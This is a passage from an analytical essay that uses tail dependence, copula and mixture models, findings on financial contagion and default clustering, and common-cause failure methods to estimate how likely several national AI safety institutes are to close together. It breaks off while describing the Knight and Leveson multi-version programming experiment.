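For AI safety institutes, F is worldwide opinion and e is local politics. Suppose worldwide opinion usually shifts mildly but occasionally shifts overwhelmingly, while local disputes stay within a familiar range. Then the worst decades will be bad nearly everywhere, and spreading institutes across countries will help least in those decades. If local politics has the more extreme swings instead, because elections can bring in governments that abolish whole departments, then an institute's worst decade will usually come from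 politics in its own country, and the other institutes will probably survive it.

Both worlds can have the same correlation between institutes. Nobody has enough data to tell which is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ by country.

The less exposed institute in a pair sets the pair's tail dependence, so a planner who adds one country that barely reacts to worldwide opinion lowers the risk that its institute will fail together with any other in the group. This holds only if worldwide opinion is the only factor the countries share, and two institutes could also depend on the same funder or alliance.

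### From extreme values to closures

The limit doesn't apply directly to closures, because in the running example each institute ends the decade either lost or intact, with no degrees of closure. A threshold model connects the limit to closures. Suppose each institute has some level of political support that nobody observes directly, and is lost when that support falls below a fixed level, set so that this happens in 17% of decades. In terms of ranks, an institute is lost when the rank of its support is 0.17 or lower, so the chance of losing both of two institutes is C(0.17, 0.17).

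Lenders use the same method. Hult and Lindskog describe a commercial model, sold by Moody's KMV, in which a firm defaults when the value of its assets falls below its debt. They point out that when firms' individual default probabilities are small, the probability that they default together depends heavily on the choice of copula.

If one institute is lost, the chance of losing the other is C(0.17, 0.17)/0.17. This is the ratio that defines tail dependence, evaluated at 17% instead of in the limit. For the invented institutes, it equals 43%, as in the last section.

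Under a Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence, losing one institute can still raise the chance of losing the other from 17% to 43%. This requires a correlation of about 0.54 between the hidden levels of support. The correlation between the losses is only 0.31 because recording each institute as "lost" or "intact" discards the near misses. Malevergne and Sornette warn that a tail dependence of zero doesn't imply that large events occur independently. For institutes with a 17% risk of loss per decade, the probabilities at that level of risk matter more than the limit that tail dependence measures.

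### Three models with the same correlation

Let Z be the chance that any given institute is lost in a particular decade. Z is high in hostile decades and low in friendly ones, and once it is fixed, the institutes' fates are independent. Hult and Lindskog call this a Bernoulli mixture model. Averaging over decades gives

- chance of losing a given institute = average of Z = 0.17
- chance of losing a given pair = average of Z² = 0.073
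- chance of losing all five = average of Z⁵.

The loss rate and the correlation determine the average and variance of Z, but not the average of Z⁵, which depends on how bad the worst decades are. Three models show how much the average of Z⁵ can vary when the loss rate and correlation stay the same.

In the gradual model, Z varies smoothly, with many safe decades, a few dangerous ones and every degree in between. A beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, describes this. Its two parameters are a = 0.17 × 0.69/0.31 = 0.378 and b = 0.83 × 0.69/0.31 = 1.847, which add up to 2.226. The number of institutes lost then follows the beta-binomial distribution, and the chance of losing all five is

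(0.378/2.226) × (1.378/3.226) × (2.378/4.226) × (3.378/5.226) × (4.378/6.226) = 1.9%.

In the partial-shock model, each decade has a 10% chance of a political shock. Each institute has an 80% chance of being lost in a decade with a shock and a 10% chance in a decade without one. The overall chance of losing a given institute is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The chance of losing a given pair is 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.073, which gives the correlation of 0.31. The chance of losing all five is 0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or 3.3%.

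In the total-shock model, each decade has a 6% chance of a shock that ends every institute. Without that shock, each institute independently has an 11.7% chance of being lost. The loss rate is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.117 = 0.17. The chance of losing both institutes in a given pair is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.117² = 0.073, so the correlation is again 0.31. The chance of losing all five is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.117⁵, or 6.0%.

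All three models have the same variance of the share lost and the same effective number of institutes, 2.2. The table gives the chance of falling short of each minimum and repeats the figures for independent institutes for comparison.

| Institutes that must survive | Independent | Gradual | Partial shock | Total shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 61% | 42% | 47% | 50% |
| At least four | 20% | 23% | 17% | 16% |
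| At least three | 3.7% | 12% | 10% | 7.3% |
| At least two | 0.36% | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| At least one | 0.014% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 6.0% |

Assuming independence would put the chance of losing everything at about one in 7,000. The true figure would be 130 times higher in the gradual model and more than 400 times higher, or 6.0%, in the total-shock model. Even 6.0% is well below the 17% risk from relying on a single large institute.

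The ranking of the three models by risk also depends on how many institutes must survive. The total-shock model is the most dangerous if at least one must survive and the least dangerous if at least three must. In the gradual model, the world rarely loses every institute, but it loses three or more in about one decade in eight. A planner would need to set the minimum before judging which kind of dependence is most dangerous.

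In each model, losing one institute raises the risk to any other to 43%, so the first loss would not help an observer tell which model is right. After two losses, the chance of losing a given third institute is 56% in the gradual model, 71% in the partial-shock model and 84% in the total-shock model. After four, the chance of losing the last one is 70%, 80% and over 99%, respectively.

These models don't cover the whole range either. If Z were 43% in two-fifths of decades and zero in the rest, the loss rate would again be 17% and the correlation 0.31, but the chance of losing all five would be only 0.6%. The total-shock model is about as bad as a mixture model with these two figures can be, because it makes decades in which nothing survives as likely as possible. So a loss rate of 17% and a correlation of 0.31 are compatible with a chance of losing all five anywhere from 0.6% to 6.0%.

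### Value at risk and very heavy tails

More dependence usually increases value at risk. Hult and Lindskog used the beta model to calculate it for 1,000 loans, each with a 1% chance of default. Value at risk here is the number of defaults that is exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 47 with a correlation of 0.01 between defaults, 155 with 0.09, and 371 with 0.5.

The opposite can happen with the five institutes. A planner might measure risk by the smallest loss that will be exceeded in no more than one decade in five. If the institutes are perfectly dependent, they all survive in 83% of decades, so this loss is zero. If they are independent, the chance of losing two or more is 20.3%, just over one in five, so the loss is two-fifths of capacity. The perfectly dependent institutes look safer by this measure, although they are far more likely to disappear together, because their 17% chance of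 total loss falls below the 20% cut-off. With a cut-off of one decade in twenty, the loss is still two-fifths for the independent institutes, but it is total for the perfectly dependent ones.

Very heavy tails can produce the same reversal at strict cut-offs. Cherubini and Neri (2018), in *Value-at-Risk Diversification of α-stable Risks*, simulated pairs of risks from the stable family of distributions, which insurers sometimes use for earthquakes and floods. Its parameter α runs from 2, which gives the normal distribution, down towards 0, and lower values mean more frequent and larger extremes. At 1 or below, the tails are so heavy that the average loss doesn't exist. Expected shortfall is an average, so it can't be used there, and value at risk is one of the few measures left.

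The ratio for each pair is the value at risk of the combined holding divided by the sum of the two separate values. A ratio below 1 means that pooling reduces risk. For independent stable risks of equal size, the ratio should be 2^(1/α − 1), because adding two of them multiplies their scale by 2^(1/α). This gives 0.71 for the normal distribution, exactly 1 when α is 1, and 1.08 when α is 0.9. Simulations with a million draws each gave ratios close to these. When α is below 1, pooling independent risks increases value at risk. An investor who holds both has two chances of a catastrophe, and the losses are so large that holding half as much of each does not make up for the extra chance.

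Cherubini and Neri expected tail dependence to make this failure worse, but found the reverse. They compared a Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence, with a t copula with 5 degrees of freedom, which has some. Both had a Kendall's tau of −0.01, meaning almost no rank correlation. With α at 0.9, the ratio was 1.07 for the Gaussian copula, so pooling hurt slightly, and 0.99 for the t copula, so pooling helped slightly. The t copula also gave lower ratios at the other values of α they tried, though for the normal distribution the gap was tiny (0.697 compared with 0.702).

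Part of the explanation is probably that tail dependence makes catastrophes overlap. If two disasters tend to strike in the same year, fewer years contain a disaster, and value at risk depends more on how many years have large losses than on how large those losses are. The simulated risks can also bring large gains. A t copula with almost no correlation pairs an extreme loss with an extreme gain about as often as with another extreme loss, so gains offset some of the losses.

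Neither reason applies well to institutes. An institute can't lose more than all of its capacity, so its losses always have a finite average, and extra funding in Ottawa wouldn't make up for a closure in London unless the Canadians could take over the work. The result could matter for the harm that follows when testing stops, if an unexamined AI system can do damage with no practical limit. If that harm is measured by value at risk, clustered failures might look no worse than scattered ones. There would still be a reason to avoid clustering, because a single surviving institute could go on testing, a benefit that value at risk doesn't measure.

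## Do correlations rise in financial crises? What the market studies found

Stock markets have decades of price records and have been through many more crises than AI safety institutes have. Researchers generally agree that share prices in different countries tend to fall together in a crash, but they disagree about how much the link between markets strengthens, because correlations look higher in volatile periods even when the link hasn't changed.

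### Large falls and large rises

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, compared the American stock market with those of Britain, France, Germany and Japan, one at a time. They used 456 months of returns, from January 1959 to December 1996. Over the whole period, the correlation with the American market ranged from 0.52 for Britain to 0.27 for Japan.

They then used extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events, to estimate the correlation between each pair of markets in extreme months alone. For each pair, they looked at returns beyond a threshold, such as 8 percentage points below average. They compared the results with simulated returns that had the same overall correlation but followed a normal distribution. The table gives their figures for America and Britain.

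| Distance from the average return | Falls | Rises | Either, if returns were normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 3 points | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 points | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 points | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 points | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

If returns were normally distributed, the correlation should shrink towards zero as the threshold becomes more extreme. It shrank for market rises, roughly as the simulation predicted, but grew for falls. When Longin and Solnik chose the best threshold for each market, the correlation averaged 0.505 for falls and 0.124 for rises across the four pairs. The difference was statistically significant for every pair except America and Japan.

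These estimates come from few months of data. The best thresholds for a large fall left between 16 and 25 such falls per market, and the estimate for America and Britain in falling markets, 0.58, has a standard error of 0.12. But the October 1987 crash doesn't explain the result, since British shares had 19 months with returns below −10%.

In *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, Ang and Chen found the same pattern inside one country. They sorted American shares into portfolios by industry, company size and other traits, and measured how each portfolio moved with the whole market between July 1963 and December 1998. When both the portfolio and the market fell, the correlation averaged about 0.88, compared with about 0.76 under a normal distribution. When both rose, they couldn't distinguish the correlation from what a normal distribution predicts. Leaving out the 1987 crash didn't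 change the result.

The effect was larger for small companies, for shares that had recently done badly, and for shares with a low beta, meaning those that usually react weakly to the market. It was also significant in traditionally defensive industries such as utilities. An investor who bought low-beta or defensive shares for protection, based on their average behaviour, would have had less protection in a falling market than she expected.

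Ang and Chen estimated what it would cost a hypothetical investor to assume wrongly that returns are normally distributed. She divides her money between two risky assets and cash, and the correlation in large joint falls is 0.10 higher than a normal distribution implies. When the assets are most closely linked, she buys too much of both, and she would need more than 1.2 cents per dollar of wealth to make up for it.

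### Why volatile periods exaggerate correlation

Suppose American and British returns are both normally distributed and their correlation is always 0.5. Longin and Solnik split such returns into two halves by the size of the American movement in either direction. The correlation is 0.21 in the half with smaller movements and 0.62 in the half with larger ones. A researcher who compared the two might conclude that markets become more closely linked in turbulent times, even though the underlying correlation is constant by assumption.

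Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, worked out how large this bias is and how to remove it. In their model, a market's return y depends on another market's return x:

y = βx + e,

where β is the strength of the link and e is everything else that moves y. Let x and y both have a variance of 1 in calm times, and let β be 0.5. The correlation is then 0.5, and e has a variance of 0.75.

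Now suppose a crisis in the first market makes the variance of x four times as large, while β and e stay as they were. The covariance of x and y rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 4 = 2. The variance of y rises only to 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 = 1.75, because part of y's movement has nothing to do with x. The correlation becomes

2 / (√4 × √1.75) = 0.76.

The second market responds to each movement in the first exactly as before. The first market's movements are just larger, so they account for more of what happens in the second. In general, if the variance of x rises by a proportion δ (here 3, because it quadruples), a true correlation ρ reads as

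ρ√((1 + δ)/(1 + δρ²)).

Forbes and Rigobon solved this for ρ, so a researcher can take the correlation measured in a crisis and calculate what it would have been in calm times.

Forbes and Rigobon applied the correction to the Hong Kong crash of October 1997, using daily share indices for 28 markets. They compared the month from 17 October with the whole period since January 1996, and counted a significant rise in a market's correlation with Hong Kong as contagion. This definition is narrower than the everyday one because it excludes markets that are always closely linked and fall together as usual, which they call interdependence.

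The correction reduced the number of markets showing contagion from 15 to one, Italy. The Dutch market's correlation with Hong Kong was 0.35 over the whole period and 0.74 in the crisis month, but the correction lowered the crisis figure to 0.40. Tests of the 1987 American crash and the 1994 collapse of the Mexican peso also showed virtually no contagion after the correction.

"Virtually no contagion" is stronger than the evidence from 1997 supports. The crisis period in these tests was one month, so the estimates were imprecise. France's corrected correlation with Hong Kong was 0.60 in that month and 0.30 over the whole period, but the difference was not statistically significant. Averaged over all the markets, the corrected correlation rose from 0.22 in the stable period to 0.32 in the crisis. The data are about as consistent with a moderate strengthening of the links between markets as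 with no change.

The correction also depends on where the extra volatility comes from. Forbes and Rigobon acknowledged that their formula assumes no unobserved shocks common to both markets and no feedback from the second market to the first. They reported preliminary work suggesting that relaxing these assumptions made little difference. Giancarlo Corsetti, Marcello Pericoli and Massimo Sbracia replied in 2005 that the test is biased towards finding no contagion, because it makes an arbitrary assumption about how much of the volatility is specific to the crisis country. Their tests of the Hong Kong crash found contagion in some countries and interdependence in others.

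In the factor model from earlier sections, two markets each respond equally to a common factor with a variance of 1 and to local events with a variance of 1, so their correlation is 0.5. If the first market's total variance quadruples because the common factor becomes more volatile, the correlation rises to 0.88. If it quadruples because of local events in that market alone, the correlation falls to 0.25. The crisis correlation could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.88 without any change in the link between the markets, and Forbes and Rigobon's 0.76 is one case in that range. If the correlation stayed at 0.5 during a purely local crisis, that would be a sign that the crisis had spread.

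Later evidence points to common causes in many volatile periods. Bua and Trecroci (2017), in *International Equity Markets Interdependence*, found that long spells of high volatility always coincided with economic slowdowns. In a later survey, *The "Big C"*, Forbes (2012) used a broader definition of contagion, the spillover from extreme negative events, and kept "interdependence" for high correlations in all conditions.

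The volatility objection is weaker against the findings of Longin and Solnik and of Ang and Chen. Both studies compared their results with those a constant correlation would produce, which already allows for the basic bias. When returns are normal, that bias is the same for rises and falls, and both studies found an excess only in falls. Volatility does tend to be higher in falling markets, which could create some asymmetry. But Longin and Solnik simulated a model with changing volatility and a constant correlation, and in that model the correlation still went to zero for extreme returns.

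### Closer markets since the 1970s

If the links between markets also strengthen slowly over decades, an average over a long period will understate today's risk. Christoffersen, Errunza and colleagues (2012) measured these links over time in *Is the Potential for International Diversification Disappearing?*, using weekly returns for 16 developed markets from 1973 to June 2009. They also studied two sets of emerging markets, with 13 countries from 1989 to 2008 and 17 from 1995 to 2009.

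Their copula allows joint crashes to be more common than joint booms, and lets the correlation drift upwards over time. For the developed markets, the average correlation between the hidden variables in the copula rose from about 0.2 in the mid-1970s to about 0.8 in 2009. As a rough guide, using the formula for the effective number, 16 equal holdings would have counted as four independent ones in the mid-1970s and 1.2 in 2009. Among emerging markets, the average correlation rose from between 0.1 and 0.2 in the early 1990s to over 0.5.

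Tail dependence rose in both developed and emerging markets and was higher for falls than for rises. In emerging markets it was still very low at the end of the sample. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that this is because emerging markets have many financial crises, but many of them stay within one country. Investors could therefore still get some protection in large downturns from emerging markets that they no longer got from diversifying across developed markets.

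The tail dependence figures rely heavily on the model. Christoffersen and colleagues approximated the limit by the chance that one market has a one-in-a-thousand bad week when another does. Their longest sample had 1,901 weeks, or about two such weeks per market, so the estimates depended mostly on the assumed shape of the copula. The rise in correlation has better support, because every week contributes to it. Still, an earlier study of 23 developed markets from 1980 to 2005, by Geert Bekaert, Robert Hodrick and Xiaoyan Zhang, found an upward trend only among European markets. Christoffersen and colleagues' sample also included the turmoil of 2007 to 2009.

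*When Diversification Fails* (Page and Panariello, 2018) covered a broader range of investments, using monthly data that began in 1970 for shares and ran to June 2017. In the worst 1% of months for American shares, their correlation with shares from other developed countries was 0.87, compared with −0.17 in the best 1%. Because 1% of the sample is only about six months, Page and Panariello also included less extreme months, with smaller weights, to make the estimates more stable.

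Most of the alternatives that investors buy to diversify behaved the same way. Corporate bonds, property and all seven of the hedge fund styles that Page and Panariello examined, including funds designed to be neutral to the market, were more correlated with American shares in the worst months than in the best. Page and Panariello also reported a calculation by Martin Leibowitz and Anthony Bova about 2008. A portfolio spread over American shares and bonds, foreign shares, emerging markets and property usually moved about 0.65% for each 1% move in American shares. During the crisis it moved 0.95%, and it did 9 percentage points worse than a plain mix of 60% American shares and 40% American bonds.

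Government bonds were different. They cushioned investors when shares fell sharply, although shares did not cushion investors when bonds fell sharply. In 2022, when interest rates rose quickly, American shares and high-grade bonds both lost more than a tenth of their value. That year fits this pattern but is outside the data that Page and Panariello used.

These samples also end before the global falls in share prices of March 2020 and April 2025, when shares dropped in nearly every large market. Those falls are consistent with the older findings on joint crashes, but they don't establish that the links between markets became stronger, since volatility was also very high.

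### Bad months and bad years

Asness, Israelov and Liew (2011), in *International Diversification Works (Eventually)*, accept that markets crash together. They argue that investors saving for decades should worry more about long slumps, which do more damage and are less likely to hit every country.

One study compared two investors in each of 22 countries, using data from 1950 to 2008 where it existed. The home investor held only shares from her own country, and the global investor put equal amounts into all 22 markets. After inflation, the home investor's worst month averaged −27.0% across the countries. The global investor lost 17.2% on average in those same months, but her own worst month, which could come at a different time, averaged −23.3%. For an American, the worst month was slightly worse with the global portfolio (−24.2%, in October 2008) than with only American shares (−21.4%,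 in October 1987).

Spreading investments across countries helped more over longer periods. The worst five-year loss averaged 57% for the home investor and 39% for the global one. During the home investor's worst five years, the global portfolio lost 16% on average. Japanese shares lost 40% after inflation in the 1990s, while a global portfolio held by a Japanese investor gained 131%. Asness and colleagues repeated the analysis 22 times, each time leaving out a different country, and concluded that no single country drove the results.

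To explain the difference, they split returns into changes in valuation, meaning the price investors will pay for a given dividend, and changes in economic performance, meaning the dividends themselves. Over a quarter, changes in valuation explained 96% of the variation in returns, and the largest part was a change common to all countries. When investors everywhere become nervous at once, prices drop everywhere, but these panics pass fairly quickly. Over 15 years, economic performance specific to each country explained 39% of the variation, compared with 1% over a quarter.

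The result depends on how evenly the investor spreads her money. Most global funds weight countries by the size of their stock markets, which on average put 50% of the money in America, 18% in Japan and 9% in Britain. Such a portfolio helped when the investor's home market was doing worst. But its own worst periods were little or no better than those of a home-only portfolio, however long she held it. Spending on AI safety institutes is even more concentrated. If their politics behaved like these markets, the reassuring long-run figures would apply to a set of institutes with much more evenly spread funding than today's.

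There is also less long-run evidence than the number of months suggests. Fifty-nine years contain fewer than 12 separate five-year periods, and the data for several countries start only in 1988.

Some of these researchers had a commercial interest in the subject. Asness and Liew were founders of AQR Capital Management, an investment firm where Israelov also worked, and Page and Panariello worked for the fund manager T. Rowe Price. The AQR group defended diversification over long periods, while the T. Rowe Price group urged investors to use additional protection against losses. Their findings are still largely compatible, because Asness and colleagues also reported that markets crash together, which university researchers found independently.

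### The mortgage securities of 2008

In the years before 2008, banks bought and pooled thousands of mortgages at a time and sold ranked claims on the repayments. Holders of senior claims were paid first, and holders of the lowest claims took the first losses in return for higher interest. This let banks turn risky loans into securities that rating agencies graded as extremely safe. The method fails if many borrowers default together.

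An invented pool shows how much depends on the assumed correlation. Each of a very large number of borrowers has a 10% chance of default, and a lender recovers nothing after a default. The senior claim loses money only if more than 30% of the borrowers default. As in the threshold model from the last section, each borrower defaults when a hidden level of financial health falls too low, and the hidden levels follow a Gaussian copula. The chance that more than a share x of borrowers default is then

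Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x))/√ρ),

where p is each borrower's chance of default, ρ is the correlation between the hidden levels, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the standard normal distribution function Φ.

| Correlation between hidden levels | Chance that the senior claim loses money |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 3.5% |
| 0.3 | 6.2% |

In every row, an average of 10% of borrowers default. Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.3 makes a loss on the senior claim about 200 times more likely. The higher correlation helps the holders of the lowest claims, because it also makes years with very few defaults more common. The senior holder resembles a planner who needs only one of the five institutes to survive, since both do worst when failures happen together.

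Banks then repeated the process by combining middle-ranking claims from many pools and selling ranked claims on the combination, known as collateralised debt obligations. Suppose a bank combines one middle claim from each of 100 pools like the one above, with a hidden correlation of 0.1. Each middle claim loses money when more than 20% of the borrowers in its pool default, which has a 6.3% chance of happening. A new senior claim loses money only if more than 20 of the 100 middle claims do. If the pools are independent of one another, the chance of that is about one in a million. If every pool depends on the same national housing market, it is 6.3%, the same as for each middle claim. Individual borrowers' bad luck has already averaged out within each pool, so combining the claims can't reduce the shared risk that remains.

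Much of the modelling used a method from David Li's *On Default Correlation* (2000). Li modelled how long each borrower would survive before defaulting, and joined these survival times with a Gaussian copula. Traders liked the method because one correlation figure could summarise a whole pool, which made prices quick to calculate and easy to compare.

The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, so it understates how often very large numbers of borrowers default together if the true copula has some. In Hult and Lindskog's simulation of 100 loans, a senior claim that could withstand 30 defaults would have looked safe under the Gaussian copula but suffered heavy losses under the t copula. The simple version of the model also kept the correlation constant, so it couldn't represent borrowers becoming more closely linked as house prices fall.

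In 2009 the journalist Felix Salmon wrote in *Wired* that Li's formula had "killed Wall Street". The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, who interviewed many people in the industry, disputed part of this story in 2014. They reported that the banks' modellers were often highly critical of the formula but kept using it because colleagues and other firms did, and because banks relied on it to control risk and set bonuses. If they are right, better mathematics alone might have changed little.

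A wrong default rate could have done as much damage as a wrong correlation. In the invented pool with a correlation of 0.1, doubling each borrower's chance of default from 10% to 20% raises the senior claim's risk from 0.7% to 14%, while tripling the correlation instead raises it only to 6.2%. Lenders had loosened their standards, and most available records came from years of rising house prices, so estimates of both default rates and correlations were likely too low. The two errors are hard to separate afterwards because a nationwide fall in house prices raises the default rate and makes borrowers default together. The formula's weakness in the tail probably added to the error, but a t copula given the same optimistic default rates would still have underestimated the losses.

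Page and Panariello give an example of how a calm sample can mislead. Using data up to February 2008, Page and two colleagues had found that mortgage-backed securities were one of the few investments that seemed to move separately from shares when shares fell. In the last quarter of 2008, mortgage-backed securities fell with everything else.

### Applying the results to institutions

Studies of how closely AI safety institutions move together should separate cuts from increases. Governments founded many of the institutes between 2023 and 2025, so a correlation calculated from those years would mostly reflect shared growth. Longin and Solnik found that stock markets were almost uncorrelated in extreme rises but strongly correlated in extreme falls. Institutes could follow the same pattern or the opposite one.

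A correlation measured in a turbulent period such as 2026 should also be compared with a benchmark, because larger political swings can raise or lower it without any change in how governments influence one another. The right benchmark depends on whether the turbulence began in one country or everywhere at once, so researchers have to identify its source before correcting for it.

The time horizon may matter even more for institutions than for shares. Investors who held on through a panic often recovered their money, and the argument by Asness and colleagues relies on this. An institute that loses model access for 17 days can resume its tests when access returns, but one that closes during a short panic may lose its staff for good and would not reopen automatically when the political mood improved. A shared shock lasting only a few months could therefore have permanent effects in several countries,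 even if their politics later diverged again.

Slow budget decisions can hide such a shock at first. Page and Panariello describe a similar problem with private equity and property, whose reported values lag behind the market. The lag smooths their returns, so they look less correlated with shares than they are, and the correlation is clearer over a full year than over a quarter. Governments often set an institute's budget several years ahead, so if political support collapsed in several countries in the same month, the institutes' budgets might not reflect it until the next spending review.

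## Common shocks, contagion and shared dependencies

In the tail dependence models, a hostile decade raised the risk to every institute at once, regardless of the cause. Planners need to know the cause, because a remedy for one kind of joint loss may not help with another.

### Three ways to fail together

A common shock is one event that directly harms several institutions. A financial crisis might force governments everywhere to cut spending, and three of them might close their AI safety institutes. Contagion is the spread of a failure from one institution or country to another. One government might close its institute, and a finance minister elsewhere might cite the closure as proof that nobody needs one. A shared dependency is an input that several institutions need and whose failure harms them all. Nonprofits in three countries might all depend on grants from a foundation that goes bankrupt.

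| | Question to ask | What would have saved the other institutes | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common shock | Did one event hit all of them? | Avoiding the event, or being less exposed to it | Countries that react differently, and reserves |
| Contagion | Did one failure cause the next? | Saving the first institute | Weaker links, such as laws and long budgets that slow down copying |
| Shared dependency | Did a common input fail? | A replacement for the input | A second supplier |

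Opening a sixth institute in a new country can help against a common shock if that country's politics differ from the rest. It does little against a shared dependency if the new institute has the same funder as the others. A second funder would not prevent contagion, where a minister copies another country's decision to close its institute. Contagion does leave some time to act, because the second institute is still open when the first one closes.

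The remedies can conflict. Institutes that work closely together can take over each other's tests after a shock, but they also tend to adopt the same tools and suppliers.

### What company defaults show about hidden causes

Companies default in clusters, and *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) considers three explanations. Firms may face the same conditions, or one default may bring down other firms, as the collapse of the Penn Central railway did in 1970. Lenders may also learn from a default, as when the scandals at Enron and WorldCom gave them reason to doubt other companies' accounts.

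The study covered 2,770 non-financial American companies, of which 495 defaulted between 1979 and 2004. It estimated each firm's default risk every month from four measures: how far the firm's assets exceeded its debts, the short-term interest rate, and the returns on the firm's shares and on the stock market over the past year. If those measures captured everything the firms had in common, defaults would be independent once the risks were known.

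To test this, Das and colleagues divided time into blocks with equal numbers of expected defaults, based on the firms' combined risk, instead of into months. The blocks were therefore shorter in bad years than in good ones. Measured this way, defaults should arrive randomly at a steady rate, so a block with eight expected defaults should usually contain between 5 and 11. The actual counts varied more than that, so some clustering remained.

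The leftover part was small, equivalent to an extra correlation of 1% to 4% between the firms' hidden levels of financial health. An earlier study had put the total correlation at 14% to 20%. Das and colleagues also warned that a common influence they hadn't measured could explain the leftover part. Adding industrial production weakened the result slightly but didn't remove it.

Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, then added such an unmeasured influence, which statisticians call frailty, to the model. They estimated its level from the defaults themselves, and the estimate rises whenever more firms fail than the measured conditions predict.

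They tried the model on the 1,813 companies in their data that were active in January 1998, of which 195 defaulted within five years. When all the firms shared one hidden factor, the model gave a 1% chance of more than 265 defaults. When each firm had its own hidden factor, it gave a 1% chance of more than 150, which made the actual outcome look almost impossible. When the firms shared the factor's unknown starting level but not its later changes, it gave a 1% chance of more than 204. Much of the risk of very many defaults therefore came from not knowing how bad conditions already were.

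The shared factor barely improved predictions for any single company. Analysts could similarly judge the political risk to each AI safety institute correctly and still badly underestimate the chance of losing several.

Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, disputed the evidence for extra clustering. They accounted for defaults bunching around the 1st and 15th of the month, when many bond payments fall due, and estimated each month's risk using only information available at the time. With both changes, most of the tests no longer rejected independence. Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, however, found strong evidence of contagion even after allowing for measured and hidden factors. They found no significant clustering beyond what those factors and contagion explained.

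These studies mostly agree that measurable conditions explain a large part of the clustering of defaults. The shares due to hidden factors and contagion are much less certain, partly because the two are hard to tell apart. After one firm defaults, a forecaster raises the estimated risk for other firms whether the default harmed them or only revealed a problem they already had. Similarly, if a government closed its AI safety institute, observers should worry more about other countries' institutes, but the closure might only have revealed that political support was already weak everywhere.

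### Galton's problem

Political scientists face the same difficulty when several governments adopt similar policies. One government's choice may have influenced another's, which they call policy diffusion. Or the governments may have reacted alike to the same conditions, as in Max Weber's example of people who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain.

This difficulty is known as Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies, and Francis Galton asked how many had developed their customs independently. Societies that had copied a neighbour or inherited a custom from shared ancestors would count as fewer separate cases, just as correlated institutes count as fewer independent ones.

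Researchers usually test for diffusion by checking whether a government becomes more likely to adopt a policy after governments it has ties with adopt it, controlling for domestic conditions. But countries with close ties also tend to be similar. Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter showed in a 2008 model that governments that learn only from their own experience can produce a pattern of adoption that looks like diffusion. Robert Franzese and Jude Hays found that studies tend to exaggerate the effect of common conditions if they ignore ties between countries, and the effect of ties if they ignore common conditions.

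The spread of AI safety institutes has the same ambiguity. Several governments set one up within a year or so of the first two. They may have copied Britain, or all reacted to the rapid progress of chatbots. The order in which they acted does little to show which happened, since governments that react to the same event at different speeds also act one after another. Ministers' statements are more informative, but a minister may cite a foreign precedent for a decision they had already made.

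### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Engineers often estimate the risk of common-cause failures without identifying every cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such failures to an American study of reactor safety in 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable every component, and the rest are independent. If each of n components fails with probability q, then

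chance that all fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The independent part shrinks quickly as n grows, so with several backups the probability that all fail is close to βq, the shared fraction of failures times the failure rate. The table applies the formula to institutes that each have a 17% chance of loss per decade.

| Number of institutes | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
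| 2 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 0.49% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.014% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.000002% | 1.7% | 5.1% |

When β is 0.1, going from five institutes to ten barely changes the chance of losing them all, while halving β roughly halves that chance. The losses of any two institutes would have a correlation of only about 0.08, but that is enough to produce the hundredfold rise in the risk of total loss that follows from Jones's estimate. The total-shock model from the discussion of tail dependence is a beta-factor model with β of about 0.35.

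The beta factor model assumes that a common cause always disables every component, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a manual from the software company PTC. This is crude, since a recession might close only three institutes out of five. More detailed models estimate how often a cause disables two components, three components and so on, and some let a component belong to several groups. France's institute could share one group with the EU's AI Office, because both are exposed to European politics, and another with every institute that uses the same testing software.

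β also lumps the causes together. A β of 0.1 could come from a worldwide recession, a shared funder or a mixture of the two, so a planner who wants to reduce it still has to find out which.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Hardware parts usually wear out at different times, so a spare is useful, but copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed N-version programming as a solution. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method gives very high reliability if the versions fail independently.

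Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same written specification, which an earlier experiment had helped clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every version.

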